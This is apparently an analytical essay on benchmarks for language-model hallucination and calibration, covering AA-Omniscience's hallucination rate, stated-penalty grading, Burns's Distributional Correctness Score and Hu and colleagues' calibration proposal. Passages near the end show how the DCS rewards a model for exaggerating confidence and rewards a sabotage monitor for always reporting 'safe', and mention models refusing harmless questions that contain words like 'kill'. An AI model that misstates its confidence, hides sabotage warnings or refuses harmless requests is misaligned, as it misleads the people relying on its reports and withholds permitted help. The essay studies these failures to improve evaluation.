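AA-Omniscience comes from the firm Artificial Analysis, whose best-known figure from it is the *hallucination rate*. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. With the three grades that Anthropic uses,

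hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + abstentions)

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate mostly reflects how readily a model answers when it is unsure. It can't measure calibration of any kind, because its formula doesn't include confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 200 questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 100 of them and a 40% chance on the other 100. The model could answer all 200 questions, or only the 100 where it is more likely to be right than wrong.

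| | Answers everything | Answers only above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 135 | 95 |
| Wrong | 65 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 100 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 5% |
| Correct minus incorrect, as a share of 200 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The model's knowledge and its probabilities are the same in both columns, but the hallucination rate falls from 100% to 5%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that the answers are reliable, either. A model that answers only 10 of 100 questions and gets 5 of them wrong has a rate of 5/95, or about 5%, although half its answers are false. The rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, much like an ECE calculated only on harmful messages. A user who receives an answer doesn't know whether it belongs to that group. To work out how often an answer is wrong, the user also needs the model's accuracy. If the hallucination rate is 59%, a model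 that gets half of all questions right is wrong in 37% of its answers, while one that gets 80% right is wrong in 13%.

Conversely, the net score that Anthropic publishes does not determine the hallucination rate. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. It could have got 57% right and abstained on the rest, for a hallucination rate of 0%, or never abstained and got 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong, for a rate of 100%. Anthropic therefore publishes the breakdown as well. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the two models know about the same amount, roughly half of the extra answers were right.

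Checking top-label calibration requires a confidence for each answer and many repeats of the same answer. On a test of factual questions from 41 topics, most answers will appear only once. An evaluator could instead check calibration by topic, which would show whether answers given with 90% confidence are correct as often in medicine as in law.

### Grading by accuracy, and stated penalties

Most benchmarks don't reward abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models keep bluffing because the tests developers compete on reward guessing, just as a school exam with no penalty for mistakes rewards a student who fills in every blank.

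When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, just as in training that rewards only correct answers. A model that admits when it doesn't know will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, and found that nine grade this way. The rubric for the tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a false statement.

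They doubt that adding more tests for hallucination would help much, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing. They propose changing those benchmarks to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. The scoring is the same as in the quiz that Tan and colleagues used to build their rewards. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams already penalise wrong answers, such as India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine. AA-Omniscience subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, which is equivalent to a threshold of 50%.

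Announcing the threshold matters as much as the penalty. If the threshold is secret, a cautious model scores best under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty, so developers will not agree on which penalty is fair. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*, and an evaluator can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds. The model doesn't have to state a probability, because the threshold at which it stops answering a question shows its confidence.

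Current models may not respond to such instructions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues announced penalties of up to 100 points, and their models still answered almost every question. That result counts against using the remedy to prompt today's models, but not against its main purpose, which is to change what developers train for. The small Qwen model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained did learn to act on stated costs when it had a reliable accuracy figure.

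The larger limitation is that every wrong answer loses the same number of points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish errors of different magnitude, and they call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a false trichotomy. In the code-review example, an error costs 6.8 units on average in case A, where most defects are minor bugs, and 45.2 in case B, where most are security flaws. A review costs 3 units, so the company should accept "safe" verdicts above 56% confidence in case A and above 93% in case B, and no single stated threshold is right for both.

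Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They are right about general exams, but a benchmark for code-review models has only one application, and its labels already distinguish bugs from flaws. It could deduct 2 points for accepting a bug, 50 for accepting a flaw and 3 for asking for a review, and state these penalties in the instructions. A model that is 90% sure of "safe" would then have to consider how the other 10% is split between bug and flaw. The benchmark could use the model's decisions to test how well it judges the alternatives, without collecting any probabilities.

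### Burns's Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that a penalty for wrong answers still ignores how a model spreads its doubt. Suppose C is the right answer to a question, and two models give these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D | I don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
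| Model 2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% |

Both models put C first with 40%. But Model 1 gives most of the remaining probability to wrong answers, while Model 2 gives most of it to "I don't know". Burns's *Distributional Correctness Score*, or DCS, separates them:

DCS = (a × p(right) − b × p(wrong)) × (1 − p(don't know))

Here p(wrong) is the total probability of all the wrong answers, and a and b are weights that the evaluator chooses, normally both 1. With both weights at 1, the score runs from −1 for complete confidence in wrong answers to 1 for complete confidence in the right one, and it is 0 for a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know". Model 1 scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19, and Model 2 scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12.

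Burns added an "I don't know" option to 12 existing benchmarks and tested six models with at most 8 billion parameters. On six of the benchmarks, all six models had negative average scores. The best score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. Burns interprets the negative scores as a sign that the models tend to hallucinate significantly.

The number of options is a simpler explanation for some of these negative scores. A model that knows nothing and gives every option, including "I don't know", the same probability gets a score that depends on that number.

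| Benchmark | Answer options | DCS of an even spread | DCS of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| MMLU | 4 | −0.32 | −0.34 to 0.19 |
| GPQA | 4 | −0.32 | −0.45 to −0.22 |
| MMLU-Pro | Up to 10 | −0.66 with ten | −0.62 to −0.35 |

On MMLU-Pro, every model scored below zero but above what an even spread over the ten answers would score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, five of the six models scored below an even spread. An even spread on GPQA, with 25% on each of the four answers and nothing on "I don't know", scores −0.5, even though it accurately reports a lack of knowledge and is calibrated if each option is right equally often. A negative DCS can therefore come from confident errors or from uncertainty expressed as even probabilities instead of through the "I don't know" option.

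The DCS captures information that accuracy misses. Two Llama models had an accuracy of exactly 0% on two-option tests but slightly positive DCS scores. Burns suggests that they failed to follow the adapted format. It seems more likely that "I don't know" was their top choice every time, because a model would have to know the answers to pick the wrong option on every question.

#### Dangerous and harmless wrong answers

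The first problem for safety work is that the formula adds together the probabilities of all the wrong answers. Suppose one monitor gives 0.90 to safe, 0.09 to slip and 0.01 to sabotage, and a second monitor swaps the last two numbers. If the log is safe, both score 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so a false suspicion of sabotage lowers the score as much as a false suspicion of a slip. If the log is sabotage, the second monitor scores −0.82 and the first −0.98, because the second gave the true answer more probability. But the first monitor would also score −0.82 if the log contained a slip, so anticipating sabotage earns no more credit than anticipating a slip. Changing the weights a and b can't fix this, because b applies to all wrong answers together.

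Probability placed on "I don't know" is also hard to use, because "I don't know" describes what the model does, unlike "none of the above", which is a claim about the log that can be true or false. A company that receives 39% on "I don't know" can't divide it between slips and sabotage, so it can't work out an expected loss.

#### Why exaggeration pays

The second problem is that the DCS is not a proper scoring rule, so a model can raise its expected score by misstating its probabilities. Suppose a model is 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of the only other one. If it reports these probabilities honestly, it scores 0.2 when the first answer is right and −0.2 when the second is, for an average of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it claims 100% for the first answer, it scores 1 or −1, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, which is five times as high.

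The same happens with any number of answers. Let m be the model's true probability for its favourite answer, and suppose it puts a share k on "I don't know" and everything else on the favourite. With equal weights, its expected score is

(2m − 1) × (1 − k)²

and no other way of dividing the 1 − k among the answers does better. If m is above one half, the best choice is k = 0, which means complete certainty. If m is below one half, the best choice is k = 1, which means complete abstention. A model trained to maximise the DCS would thus stop reporting any doubt and would behave as it would under a stated threshold of 50%. The pattern of doubt that the score was designed to capture would disappear.

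In monitoring, DCS would reward leaving out a warning of sabotage. Suppose 90% of a group of logs are safe, 1% contain slips and 9% contain sabotage. A monitor that reports exactly these probabilities has an average DCS of about 0.64, while one that always reports 100% safe scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Brier's original score, where lower is better, favors the first monitor, with 0.18 against 0.20.

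Burns replies that the DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule because it is meant to reward trustworthy behaviour, above all abstaining rather than giving a confident wrong answer. Burns considers it meaningless to ask how often each option of a factual question is correct, because such a question has one fixed answer, whereas tomorrow's rain is uncertain.

That is a fair defence of the DCS as a measure of behaviour on quizzes, where nobody acts on the 27% that a model gave to option B, but it is less convincing as an argument against calibration. Whether a log contains sabotage is also settled before the monitor reads it, yet an evaluator can still collect all the logs given a 9% probability of sabotage and count how many contain it, without treating any single case as random. A company deciding whether to investigate needs the 9% to be accurate, and the DCS gives the model a reason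 to report zero instead.

### The case for making calibration a main target

Hu and colleagues want calibration to become a main target of evaluation alongside accuracy. They argue that failures which researchers usually study separately are all mismatches between the probabilities a model produces and those it should produce, and they sort these into four kinds:

- *Probabilistic*: the model can't follow a distribution that the user specifies. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time.
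- *Semantic*: stated confidence doesn't match how often the answers are correct.
- *Distributional*: the model gives a narrow range of answers where many would be valid, as when its stories repeat the same clichés.
- *Metacognitive*: the model misjudges its own abilities, and so fails to use a tool or ask for help when it should.

Hu and colleagues write that current measures such as the ECE come directly from classification, where a model picks from a fixed set of labels. They consider these measures valuable but increasingly insufficient for models that also write, simulate people and act as agents. They still want every benchmark to report a measure such as the ECE or the Brier score next to accuracy. They also call for measures of diversity, agent benchmarks that compare confidence with success on the whole task, and the return of calibration curves to model reports.

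Hu and colleagues offer evidence against the view that better models will become calibrated without special effort. In their study of models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones accumulated errors during writing at essentially the same rate as the smaller ones. The evidence from agents is more mixed, since Rabanser and colleagues found clearly better calibration in recent models. Even if users want one direct answer and dislike hedging, a system's designer still needs to know the confidence, if only to decide when to show one answer and when to call a human. The designer can decide separately whether to show the confidence to users.

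The proposal would fill much of the gap in published reports, but it would not change how they treat the answers a model doesn't choose. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues define perfect calibration by grouping answers by confidence alone, which is confidence calibration. They give two reasons for scoring only the model's answer. The first is that later decisions act on that answer, and the second is that checking the correctness of every possible answer is impractical. The second reason is strong for free text, which has endless possible answers, but weak for a monitor with three labels. The first leaves out that the right action can depend on what else might be true, as it does for the code-review company in cases A and B.

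Full and class-wise calibration also apply to classifiers, so classification itself doesn't explain the narrowness. Anyone following the advice to publish a Brier score for a benchmark would have to specify whether the score covers the whole list of probabilities or only the probability that the chosen answer is right.

Hu and colleagues come closest to what a safety team needs when they discuss refusals. They describe a model's decision to refuse a request as resting on an implicit estimate of the probability of harm, which is too high when the model rejects a harmless question because it contains a word like "kill". That estimate is the probability of a named event, like the chance of a security flaw. A developer who published a reliability diagram for these estimates on realistic traffic would let customers set their own thresholds. Hu and colleagues recommend this division of work between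 those who supply models and those who build on them.
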